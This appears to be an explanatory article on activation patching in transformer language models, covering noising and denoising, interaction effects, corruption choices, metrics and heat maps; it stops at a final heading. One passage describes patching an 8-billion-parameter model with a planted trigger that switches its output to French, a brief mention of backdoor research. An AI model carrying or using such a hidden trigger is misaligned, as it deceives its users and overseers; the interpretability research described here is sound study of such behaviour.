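# Activation patching in transformers: what changing one internal state shows about later states and about the computations between them

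## States and computations in a transformer

Activation patching is a method for studying how a neural network produces its output. A researcher runs the network on one input and records some of the values it computes along the way. The researcher then runs it on a second input and, partway through, replaces one or more values with the recorded ones. The weights (the numbers learned in training) stay the same, and the rest of the run proceeds normally. If the output differs from what the second input normally gives, the replacement caused the difference. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) also lists the names interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis for the technique. It belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by how its parts work.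 Much of that research concerns transformers, the kind of network behind large language models.

### From text to scores

A transformer language model first splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Models differ in how they split text. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a patching tool for non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. *Transformer Dynamics* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2025) studies Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

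A layer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and it consists of several heads working in parallel. From each token's vector, a head computes a query, a key and a value by multiplying the vector by three learned matrices. It compares the query of token $i$ with the key of each token $j$ that it may draw on, and converts the results into proportions $\alpha_{ij}$ that add up to one. Then it mixes the value vectors in those proportions and multiplies the mixture by a fourth learned matrix:

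$$\text{head output at token } i = W_O \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j$$

The query and key matrices determine where a head takes information from, and the value and output matrices determine what it passes on. The other part of the layer, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (the "neurons"), and multiplies by a second matrix to produce a vector of the original length.

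Each part adds its output to the vector it receives instead of replacing that vector. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the resulting running sum the residual stream. They stress that the stream only carries what the layers add and does no processing itself. Information stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

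After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts each token's vector into scores, called logits, for every token in the vocabulary. A normalising step turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. The model makes a prediction at every position in the text, but only the one at the last position matters for continuing it. To write more than one token, software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

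### The update rule

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the whole procedure in three lines. Let $h_i^{(l)}$ be the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$, with $h_i^{(0)}$ the vector that enters the first layer. Then, with the details of the MLP folded into one symbol,

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

where attention supplies the first added term and the MLP supplies the second:

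$$a_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{attn}^{(l)}\big(h_1^{(l-1)}, h_2^{(l-1)}, \dots, h_i^{(l-1)}\big)$$

$$m_i^{(l)} = \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)}\big)$$

Three terms follow from these equations:

- A **state** is a vector $h_i^{(l)}$: what the transformer holds for one token after one layer. Other authors call it a hidden state or a residual-stream activation.
- A **contribution** is what a component adds to a state in a given run: $a_i^{(l)}$, $m_i^{(l)}$, or the share of $a_i^{(l)}$ that comes from a single head. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, go down to single MLP neurons, each of which adds some multiple of its own fixed vector.
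- A **computation** is a function such as $\mathrm{attn}^{(l)}$ or $\mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$. The model's weights fix it, and it is the same function for every input.

Applying the first equation over and over gives

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{l}\big(a_i^{(k)} + m_i^{(k)}\big)$$

so a state is the token's starting vector plus everything that the layers have added at that token since. The sum looks as though one could take out a term and leave the others standing. One can't, in general, because each contribution is a nonlinear function of earlier states: change an early term and the later terms change too.

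### The grid of states

The states form a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. In the second equation, attention at token $i$ takes in only the states of tokens $1$ to $i$. This restriction, called the causal mask, stops a model from using later text to predict earlier text. A state $h_i^{(l)}$ is thus an input to the next layer's attention at token $i$ and at every token after it. Across any number of layers, $h_i^{(l)}$ can affect $h_j^{(k)}$ only if $k > l$ and $j \geq i$.

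For a text of five tokens and a model of four layers, a change to the state of token 3 after layer 2 has this reach:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 4 | no effect | no effect | can change | can change | can change |
| After layer 3 | no effect | no effect | can change | can change | can change |
| After layer 2 | no effect | no effect | **patched** | no effect | no effect |
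| After layer 1 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |
| Layer 0 | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect | no effect |

With $L$ layers and $T$ tokens, patching the state at layer $l$ and token $i$ can affect $(L-l)(T-i+1)$ other states, here $2 \times 3 = 6$. The states that could have influenced the patched one are those at layers 0 and 1 and tokens 1 to 3.

No attention follows the final layer, so changing a state in the last row cannot alter the prediction of the next token unless that state is at the last token. Changing a state at an earlier token can alter the prediction if the change is made one layer earlier, because one round of attention remains.

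The rule covers only which states a change can affect. Whether a given change has a noticeable effect on them depends on the weights and the text, and can only be found by experiment. The rule also holds only for models with a causal mask. In BERT, an older transformer in which each token draws on text to its left and right, a patch can affect every token's state in the next layer.

### A whole layer and a single state

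The states in one row of the grid together determine everything above that row, because the model computes each later value from them using fixed weights and known token positions. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) state as a proposition in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* that all the states at any one layer together determine the probabilities of the next token, however those states came about. Queries, keys and values add no information to the set, because the model computes them from the states.

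They also tested this by running the small model SmolLM2-135M on "What is the capital of Australia?" and "What language is spoken in France?", then replacing every state of one layer in the France run with the corresponding state from the Australia run. Whichever of the 30 layers they chose, the model answered "Canberra", with exactly the same probabilities as in the Australia run. A second model with 24 layers gave the same result. The equations require this result, so the test confirms that the software implements them correctly, but it doesn't show how either model stores facts about capitals.

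Replacing a single state gives no such guarantee, because the other states in its row still come from the destination prompt and later attention will mix them with the new one. Lincroft and colleagues show a case where one state was enough. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", their model predicted "Rome". They then ran the model on a matching prompt about the Eiffel Tower, took the state after layer 20 at the token "Tower", and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The prediction became "Paris". The architecture does not ensure this result, so it is evidence that, in this particular model, that one state held enough information by layer 20 to change the answer to "Paris".

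Because each row determines the next, some researchers treat depth as time and the rows as successive moments of a dynamical system. *Truth as a Trajectory* (Damirchi, Meza De la Jara et al., 2026) writes the update as $h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(h_l)$, which has the form of a step in Euler's method, the simplest way to solve a differential equation numerically. In this view, the difference between successive states is a velocity, and researchers can test whether a disturbed state returns to its original trajectory. Fernando and Guitchounts ran a similar test by moving states to chosen points and following them through later layers.

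The analogy with a recurrent network is limited because each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, as the subscript on $f_l$ indicates. A standard recurrent network applies the same function at every step, so a state means the same thing whenever it occurs. In a transformer, a vector copied from layer 10 into layer 20 is processed by functions trained on different inputs, so its effect there may not resemble its effect at layer 10. A token's next state also depends on the states of all earlier tokens, which the compact notation leaves out, so a single column of the grid is not a self-contained system.

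### What a patch changes and what it leaves alone

A transformer's internal states, or activations, change with the input, while its weights stay fixed. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes a network's parameters as implementing algorithms that transform its activations step by step into an output. Patching changes the activations and leaves these algorithms in place.

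Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, give a definition close to what the software does. The model computes its states in order, each one after the states it depends on. When it comes to a chosen location, a supplied value goes in where the computed one would have gone, and the computation continues. The run that the value comes from is the source run, and the run that receives it is the destination run. (The literature also has "donor" for the one, and "target", "recipient" or "base" for the other.)

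A patch at token $i$ and layer $l$ sets $h_i^{(l)}$ to a constant $\tilde{h}$ instead of computing it with the update rule. The model still computes every other state with the same equations, so any difference in later states is due to the new value.

The deletion also cuts the state off from whatever would have computed it. If a patch makes the destination run produce the source run's answer, then the later layers can get from $\tilde{h}$ to that answer in the presence of the destination run's other states. The patch doesn't show how the earlier layers built $\tilde{h}$ in the source run. It also doesn't block every effect of the earlier states at token $i$. The state just below, $h_i^{(l-1)}$, still feeds layer $l$'s attention at later tokens, so information that the patch overwrites at token $i$ may already have passed to those tokens.

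A patch can change how a later component responds to small changes in its input, even though the component still computes the same function. For example, a neuron that outputs $\max(0, x)$ gives 0 at $x = -1$, and small changes in $x$ don't affect its output. If a patch upstream raises $x$ to 2, the neuron gives 2, and any small change in $x$ changes the output by the same amount. The neuron's weights are the same, but $x$ now falls in a different part of the function. Attention behaves similarly. The proportions $\alpha_{ij}$, which many authors call "attention weights", are not weights in the sense used here, because the model recomputes them in every run from the current states. A patch can therefore make a later head draw on different tokens without changing the head's matrices.

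Patching a contribution instead of a state is an intermediate case. Replace the MLP's contribution $m_i^{(l)}$ with a value $\tilde{m}$ from another run, and the resulting state is

$$h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + \tilde{m} = h_i^{(l)} + \big(\tilde{m} - m_i^{(l)}\big)$$

where $h_i^{(l)}$ and $m_i^{(l)}$ on the right are the unpatched values. For everything downstream this is just a state patch with a particular mixed value: one term comes from the source run and the rest of the sum from the destination run. (With an attention contribution or a single head there is an extra step, because the MLP of the same layer receives the changed sum and may respond to it.) The difference lies in what the patch disconnects. The component's weights are intact, but at that token, in that run, its output no longer depends on its input. A component that always returned $\tilde{m}$ would have given the same result.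 So the experiment holds one computation's output constant without altering the computation itself, and it belongs neither with pure changes of state nor with changes of weights.

A large effect from such a patch is also weaker evidence about the component than it may seem. Sun and colleagues point out that a component can look critical because it gathers or amplifies a signal from upstream, while the weights that implement the ability are elsewhere. The patch shows that the component's contribution matters in that run, but not which weights are responsible for the ability.

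### Where the method comes from

The idea came to language model research from causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that studies intermediate causes. In the stock example, a drug affects a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, which makes it a mediator. *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann et al., 2020) treats a transformer as a causal graph from input to output, with individual neurons and attention heads as mediators.

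They studied gender bias. In one example, the model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4% after "The nurse said that", a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was about 13.1. To find how much of this shift passes through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the text and set the neuron to the value it takes when the text has "man". A patch measures this indirect effect. To measure the direct effect, they changed "nurse" to "man" but held the neuron at its value for "nurse". Researchers can run a model on the same sentence under any intervention, whereas a drug trial can never observe the same patient both with and without the drug.

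Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) introduced the interchange intervention in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*. They replaced a vector inside BERT with the vector from the same location on another input, and compared the new output with the output of a short hand-written algorithm after the corresponding swap. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) built this into a general method for testing whether a network carries out a proposed algorithm, in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*. The theoretical paper *Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines the intervention for any causal model as setting some variables to the values they would have had under a different input.

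Meng and colleagues studied both states and computations in GPT models. They treated the grid of states as a causal graph and patched states in it to find where a model processes a fact about a subject. The results suggested that MLPs in the middle layers do this processing. To test this interpretation, they edited the weights of a single MLP so that the model would give a different fact.

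## Patching one state and choosing what to put in its place

Heimersheim and Nanda set out the steps of a patching experiment with an example about two landmarks:

1. Pick two prompts that differ in one respect and lead to different outputs, such as "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in".
2. Run the model on the first prompt (the source) and store its states.
3. Run it on the second prompt (the destination) without interfering, and record the output.
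4. Run the second prompt again, overwriting the state at the chosen layer and token with the stored one.
5. Compare the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" with those in the two ordinary runs.

Repeating steps 4 and 5 for other layers and tokens gives a sweep, and one stored source run serves the whole of it.

The prompts have to line up token by token, or there is no corresponding state to copy. A landmark's name may be one token or four, so matching the prompts takes some care. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), a study of how models process damaged text, drops every pair of prompts with different token counts. Its patching experiments also exclude the kinds of damage that add or delete words.

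Often only one of the two prompts elicits the behaviour under study, and researchers call it the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt. Denoising copies clean values into the corrupted run, and noising copies corrupted values into the clean run. When both prompts elicit the same kind of behaviour with different answers, as the two landmarks do, the labels are arbitrary, so noising for "Paris" is the same experiment as denoising for "Rome". *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) uses this symmetry on 160 pairs of prompts that contrast short-term and long-term preferences. It denoises each pair once in each direction, which amounts to both denoising and noising.

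To put effects on a common scale, let $m$ be a number that measures the behaviour, for instance the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome". Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, divides the change that a patch causes by the gap between the two ordinary runs:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it fully restored the clean value. For noising, it is more natural to report the share of the gap that the patch removes, which is 1 minus the expression above. Values can fall below 0 or above 1, which Zhao takes as a sign that the patched state interacts nonlinearly with the rest of the model. If the two ordinary runs barely differ, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio means little.

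### A network small enough to work by hand

Take a network with two tokens and two layers, in which every state is a single number. In each layer, attention at token 2 adds half of token 1's previous state. Token 1 attends to nothing. The MLP then adds $\max(0, x-2)$, where $x$ is the state after attention:

$$x_1^{(l)} = h_1^{(l-1)}, \qquad x_2^{(l)} = h_2^{(l-1)} + 0.5\,h_1^{(l-1)}, \qquad h_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \max\big(0,\, x_i^{(l)} - 2\big)$$

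The output is token 2's state after layer 2. The clean (source) inputs are 2 and 1, and the corrupted (destination) inputs are 0 and 1.

| | Clean run: token 1, token 2 | Corrupted run: token 1, token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| After layer 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 1 |
| After layer 2 | 2, **4** | 0, **1** |

In the clean run's second layer, token 2 starts at 2 and receives 1 from token 1. The sum, 3, is 1 above the MLP's threshold, so the MLP adds 1 and the output is 4. In the corrupted run, token 2 receives nothing from token 1 and the MLP adds nothing, so the output is 1, which is 3 lower than in the clean run.

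If we copy token 1's layer-1 state, which is 2, into the corrupted run, token 2 still starts the second layer at 1 and receives 1, for a total of 2. The MLP adds nothing because the total must exceed 2 to have an effect, so the output is 2 and the recovery is 1/3. Copying token 2's layer-1 state instead gives $2 + 0 = 2$, so the recovery is again 1/3. Copying both states gives an output of 4.

| Layer-1 states overwritten | Denoising: output | Share of gap closed | Noising: output | Share of gap removed |
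|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Both | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The single effects add up to 2/3 with denoising and 4/3 with noising because of the MLP. Of the gap of 3, one unit comes from token 1 through attention, one comes from token 2's own state, and the MLP adds the third only when both of the others are present. Denoising one state never triggers the MLP, so each patch restores only one unit. Noising one state always switches the MLP off, so each patch removes two units. Both sets of figures are correct, but denoising measures a state's effect while the other state is corrupted, and noising measures it while the other is clean.

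### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, turn this observation into a general result. They define the interaction between a component and everything that bypasses it from four runs:

$$\text{interaction} = Y_{\text{clean}} - Y_{\text{denoised}} - Y_{\text{noised}} + Y_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Here $Y$ is the output, and the two middle terms come from patching that one component in each direction. The paper proves that the noising effect always equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. For either token in the toy network, the noising effect is $4 - 2 = 2$, the denoising effect is $2 - 1 = 1$, and the interaction is $4 - 2 - 2 + 1 = 1$, so $2 = 1 + 1$.

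Every component of a transformer has a bypass, because the residual stream carries earlier information around it. The interaction between a component and its bypass can be larger when the change of prompt moves either one further, or when the downstream function curves more sharply between the four runs. If everything downstream were linear, the interaction would be zero and the two directions of patching would agree.

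The two directions can therefore rank components differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small in both directions on several tasks. On subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ in one singular or plural word, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. In indirect object identification, the model has to complete a sentence such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, but only 0.509 when it replaced all the names with unrelated ones. With unrelated names, the correlation in the larger GPT-2 medium was 0.15. On a task about which of two years is later, the correlation in GPT-2 XL was 0.10. A ranking of heads from one direction alone is therefore fairly reliable for closely matched prompts, but nearly useless for some prompts that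 differ more.

The result of patching several components at once also depends on interactions among them. In GPT-2 small, noising all 144 heads reduced the preference for the right name less than noising only the 26 heads in the known circuit for the task (the set of components that together produce the behaviour). Interactions also occur outside language models. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) compared the sum of single-component effects with the total effect in transformers trained on gene-expression data. In 10 of 16 comparisons the two differed by more than sampling error, and the median lower bound on the discrepancy was 73% of the total effect.

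### AND, OR, "sufficient" and "necessary"

Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to explain why patching in the two directions gives different results. Each circuit has three components, A, B and C, and only C connects to the output.

In the first circuit, C computes A AND B. Denoising A or B alone does nothing because the other is still corrupted, but denoising C alone restores the behaviour. Noising any of the three breaks the behaviour, so noising finds the whole circuit in one pass.

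In the second, C computes A OR B. Denoising any one of the three restores the behaviour. Noising only A or only B has no effect because the other is still clean, so noising one state at a time identifies only C.

The toy network sits between an AND gate and plain addition. With a strict AND, each single denoising patch would recover nothing, and with plain addition each would recover half. If the MLP *subtracts* $\max(0, x-2)$ instead of adding it, no state can exceed 2 and the network becomes an OR gate. The clean run now ends at 2 and the corrupted run still ends at 1. Denoising either layer-1 state gives 2, which is a full recovery, and noising either also gives 2, which removes nothing. The interaction is $2 - 2 - 2 + 1 = -1$. Positive interactions thus go with components that are needed together, and negative ones with components that can replace each other.

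Trained models contain both kinds. On the indirect-object task, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads that detect a repeated name score near zero under denoising, because their output is useful only while other heads are active. Noising gives low scores to "backup" heads, which can take over when the heads that normally copy the answer fail.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use the disagreement between noising and denoising to sort connections between components. They search for important connections with each method, then label those found only by noising AND, those found only by denoising OR, and those found by both ADDER, meaning that their effects sum. They checked the labels in GPT-2 small by cutting connections into the same component. Cutting one AND connection did about as much damage as cutting two, cutting one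 OR connection did little, and cutting two ADDER connections did clearly more damage than cutting one. The OR connections came almost exclusively from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups. Some ADDER connections get the wrong label if one search keeps many more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues stop the searches where the two numbers are about equal.

Heimersheim and Nanda summarise a successful denoising patch as "sufficient to restore" the behaviour and a successful noising patch as "necessary to maintain" it. A denoised state restores the behaviour in a run that already has everything the two prompts share, and in which all later layers still work, so it isn't sufficient to produce the behaviour by itself. A state is necessary to maintain the behaviour if the clean run fails when that state takes its corrupted value, but other routes to the behaviour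 could still exist.

Noising and denoising can give very different results, as a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" shows. A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". When the corrupted prompts are random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings are necessary, while denoising shows that only the neuron is sufficient. The neuron's clean value already reflects the earlier steps of the clean run, so those steps don't need to be restored separately.

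A component can also be sufficient for a decision even when no single component is necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves this for a simplified model in which several components each add a weighted amount to a decision. If every component differs enough between the prompts to flip the decision, patching any one will flip it, but removing any one may change nothing. In this model, the effect of a patch depends on how much a component's value differs between the two prompts, while the effect of removal depends on the value itself. If a component's value is 5 on one prompt and 6 on the other, patching changes it by 1, while removal changes it by 5 or 6, depending on the prompt.

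Running both directions for single components reveals pairs like those in the toy network, but it can miss larger groups. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, propose measuring what a component adds to every possible combination of the others. Its unique part is the smallest gain. Its redundancy is the gain it brings alone minus the smallest gain, and its synergy is the largest gain minus the gain alone. In the original toy network, patching either layer-1 state adds 1/3 to recovery alone and 2/3 when the other is already in place, so its unique part is 1/3, its redundancy 0 and its synergy 1/3. In the OR version the figures are 0, 1 and 0. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the method separated redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that work only together. The method is hard to scale because ten components already have 1,024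 combinations, and each further component doubles the number.

### Which difference the prompts isolate

A patch can detect only what differs between the two prompts. In the toy network, token 2's input is 1 in both runs, so patching it at layer 0 changes nothing. The output still depends on that input, since changing it to 0 would make the clean run end at 2 instead of 4.

With "The Colosseum is in", a model has to process several things at once. The sentence is in English, it concerns a location, and the landmark is the Colosseum. Heimersheim and Nanda show how the choice of the other prompt picks one of these out:

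- "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, so patches locate states that carry the landmark's identity or the answer that follows from it.
- An Italian version of the sentence changes the language but not the landmark or the fact, so patches locate states that carry the language.
- Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" keeps the landmark and changes the attribute to recall.

Patching between the first pair of prompts can't show how the model determines that it should name a place, because both prompts ask for one. A near-zero effect means only that the patched state doesn't carry the difference between the two prompts. The state may still matter to the answer in other ways.

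*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) applies the same idea to letter counting. Its clean prompt asks for the number of a's in "apple". One corrupted prompt changes the word to "ada", another changes the letter to "p", and a third changes both. Comparing the three sets of patches shows which states track the word and which track the letter.

Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt a prompt for the indirect-object task. In the clean prompt, John and Mary go to the store and John gives something to someone, so the right answer is Mary, the second name.

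| Names in the corrupted prompt | What changes | What a patch can trace |
|---|---|---|
| John and Mary ... Mary | The answer's name and its position | Both together |
| Mary and John ... Mary | The answer's name, while its position stays second | The name alone |
| John and Mary ... Alice | No name occurs twice | That a name occurs twice |
| Alice and Bob ... Charlie | Every name | Everything that depends on the names |

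They recommend small changes for exploring, because these help establish what each component tracks, and broad changes for confirming a hypothesis about the whole circuit. The interaction results give another reason to explore with small changes, which is that they also bring the two directions closer together.

The choice of which token to corrupt can determine which components patching detects. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) corrupted only the second occurrence of the repeated name. Most of the patching variants they tested detected just one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every variant detected all three.

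### Matched prompts, noise, means and zeros

Matched prompts aren't always available, and researchers have used several substitutes. In the toy network's clean run, token 2's layer-1 state is 2. Overwriting it with 1, its value in the corrupted run, gives an output of 2 and removes 2/3 of the gap. Overwriting it with 1.5, the mean over the two prompts, gives 3 and removes 1/3. Overwriting it with 0 gives 1 and removes the whole gap. Only the replacement differs between the three cases, so a figure for the state's importance is meaningless unless the replacement is specified.

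Zero ablation sets the value to zero and needs no second prompt. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, recommends it for cases where no contrasting pair exists. Its weakness is that zero has no special meaning to the model. Zeroing a state removes everything it carries, including what both prompts would have shared, and the later layers receive an input unlike those they met in training. Mean ablation uses the average over a dataset. This keeps whatever is common to the whole dataset and removes what is particular to the prompt, and Heimersheim and Nanda consider it slightly more principled. (Random vectors of the same length have another use, as a control for the effect of disturbing a state at all, as in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026).)

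Adding Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key tokens, such as those of "Colosseum", creates a corrupted run without a second prompt. The patches themselves then restore clean values, as in ordinary denoising. Meng and colleagues corrupted their prompts this way in 2022.

A year later, Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing the key tokens by similar ones. On 145 pairs of factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a clear peak for MLPs around layer 16. With matched tokens the peak was hardly noticeable, and across settings it was two to five times lower. They also found signs that noise disturbs more than the fact in question. In clean indirect-object prompts, the heads that copy the answer gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With a matched replacement, they attended to the other name in the same way. With noise, they split their attention, giving 0.26 to one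 name and 0.21 to the other. Restoring an earlier group of heads that steers them recovered the full logit difference under matched replacement (1.04) but only about half under noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda recommend matched prompts wherever the tokens line up. They don't claim that the noise results are illusory, and in some arithmetic tasks the matched prompts gave the sharper peak.

Those tests used models of up to 6 billion parameters. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model with a planted trigger of nine Latin tokens that switches its output from English to French. They corrupted the trigger either with noise or with common English words such as "the" and "of". Under noise, the model produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters or scraps of code,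 in 6 of 10 test cases. Restoring the last token's state at layer 3 recovered 1% of the effect under noise and 47% with ordinary words. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results of the two methods were within about three percentage points of each other. They attribute the early gap to the model assembling the trigger from several tokens in layers 3 to 7, where noise leaves the heads nothing usable to combine with the restored state. The 2023 concern therefore applies to this newer model too, but mainly in the early layers.

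Noise can also make recovery scores hard to compare by changing the denominator of the recovery formula, which is the gap between the clean and corrupted runs. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studies a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collider experiments. Gaussian noise made this model so confident in one class that the gap changed sign. A positive recovery under noise would then mean a change in the opposite direction from a positive recovery under the other corruptions.

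### Probability, logit difference and KL divergence

The last choice is what to measure. The probability of the right answer is the easiest quantity to understand, but it responds unevenly to the components' effects because they add to logits, and the final normalising step is exponential. If a component raises one token's logit by 2 and leaves the others alone, the token's probability may rise from 0.1% to 0.7%, or from 27% to 73%, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda show this for a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in GPT-2 medium. Around layer 17, the logit difference rises modestly while the probability of the right answer jumps. The probability then levels off near its maximum, though the logit difference can still grow. The answer's rank among all tokens is an even cruder measure, and it jumps around layer 15, when the right answer's logit passes those of the last few tokens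 ranked above it.

The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one. It is nearly linear in what the components add to the final state, so effects of equal size get similar scores even at different starting points. Components that raise both logits equally don't change it, so a head that promotes all names equally has no effect on the difference between Mary and John. Kulumba and colleagues apply the measure to groups of tokens by subtracting the average logit of a set of English tokens from that of a set of French ones.

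KL divergence compares the whole distribution over next tokens with the one in the clean run:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P) = \sum_t P_{\text{clean}}(t) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(t)}{P(t)}$$

KL divergence is 0 when the two distributions are identical, and the more a patch lowers it, the more successful the patch is. This measure suits cases without two obvious candidate answers. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that a large shift among improbable tokens barely affects KL divergence, although it may reflect a real change inside the model. This is because, for small changes, KL divergence is half the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its probability. Any change among the likely tokens also affects KL divergence, whether or not it concerns the behaviour under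 study.

In 2023, Zhang and Nanda showed that results can differ greatly depending on whether effects are measured in probability or logit difference. They patched MLPs in GPT-2 XL on factual prompts and compared the total effect at the subject's last token with that at its middle tokens. With matched prompts, the last token's effect was 4.33 times as large in probability but only 1.22 times as large in logit difference. The prominence of the last subject token, which was central to Meng and colleagues' account of where models process facts, therefore depends partly on the measure.

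Measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads on the indirect-object task. In Zhang and Nanda's corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that on average. Patching one of the two heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of the drop of about 0.027 they required for detection. When they replaced all the names, the right name's probability was 0.0005 before patching, and neither head was detectable. Both were detectable with the logit difference, which has no lower bound.

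They recommend the logit difference for this reason, and Heimersheim and Nanda also trust it most where measures disagree. But it can make a patch that only does damage look like a partial recovery. Suppose the difference is +3 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. A patch that only removes the model's ability to tell the two answers apart brings the difference to 0, which counts as a 50% recovery under the formula. Looking at the two logits separately reveals the problem, because the wrong answer's logit will have fallen while the right answer's has hardly risen.

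## Reading a sweep over layers and token positions

Researchers usually plot the results of a sweep as a heat map, with a column for each token, a row for each layer and a colour for the recovery. For the toy network, denoising one state at a time gives this map:

| State overwritten | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 |
| After layer 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Layer 0 | 1 | 0 |

The top and bottom rows would look the same for any weights. Token 1 is the only input that differs between the prompts, so overwriting its layer-0 state turns the corrupted run into the clean one. Token 2's last state is the output, so overwriting it copies in the clean answer. Only the middle row depends on what the network has learned. At that layer, attention has already moved part of the difference to token 2, and overwriting either token's state alone is not enough to restore the output.

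The same cells are high by construction in a full-sized model. If the prompts differ at one token, patching that token's layer-0 state recovers the full effect, and so does patching the last token's state after the last layer. If they differ at several tokens, the layer-0 patch is guaranteed to recover the full effect only when it covers all of them. Tokens before the first difference have identical states in both runs, so their columns are zero. The informative cells are the ones in between, which show the layers at which the effect leaves one token and appears at another, and any intermediate tokens it passes through.

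Nanda's *Attribution Patching* works through such a map for GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to". The corrupted prompt has "Mary" in place of the second "John", so the right answer changes from "Mary" to "John". In the lower layers, only the second name's column shows a large effect. Around layers 7 and 8, the effect fades there and appears at the final "to", without appearing at "gave", "the" or "bag" in between. We already knew that the effect would start at the second name, where the prompts differ, and end at the final "to", where the model predicts the next word. The sweep also shows at which layers the effect moves, how sharply it moves, and that it skips the positions in between.

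The map doesn't show what the model computes with the information. In the known circuit, attention heads detect the repeated name at its second occurrence, and heads in layers 7 and 8 carry the result to the last token. A model that carried the name to the last token and checked for repetition there could produce the same map.

The cells also don't sum to the whole gap. In the toy map, they sum to 2.67, although the gap is 1. The state after layer 5 contains most of what the state after layer 4 contained, so a run of high cells in one column usually reflects a single piece of information that stays in place, not separate contributions.

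A map from one pair of prompts also reflects incidental details of their wording. Nanda notes that a fixed bias towards "John", the more common name, accounts for about 1 of a logit difference of 3. Swapping the roles of the two prompts and averaging the results cancels this bias. Researchers group tokens by role, such as "last token of the subject", so that they can average over sentences of different lengths.

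### Tracing facts in GPT-2 XL

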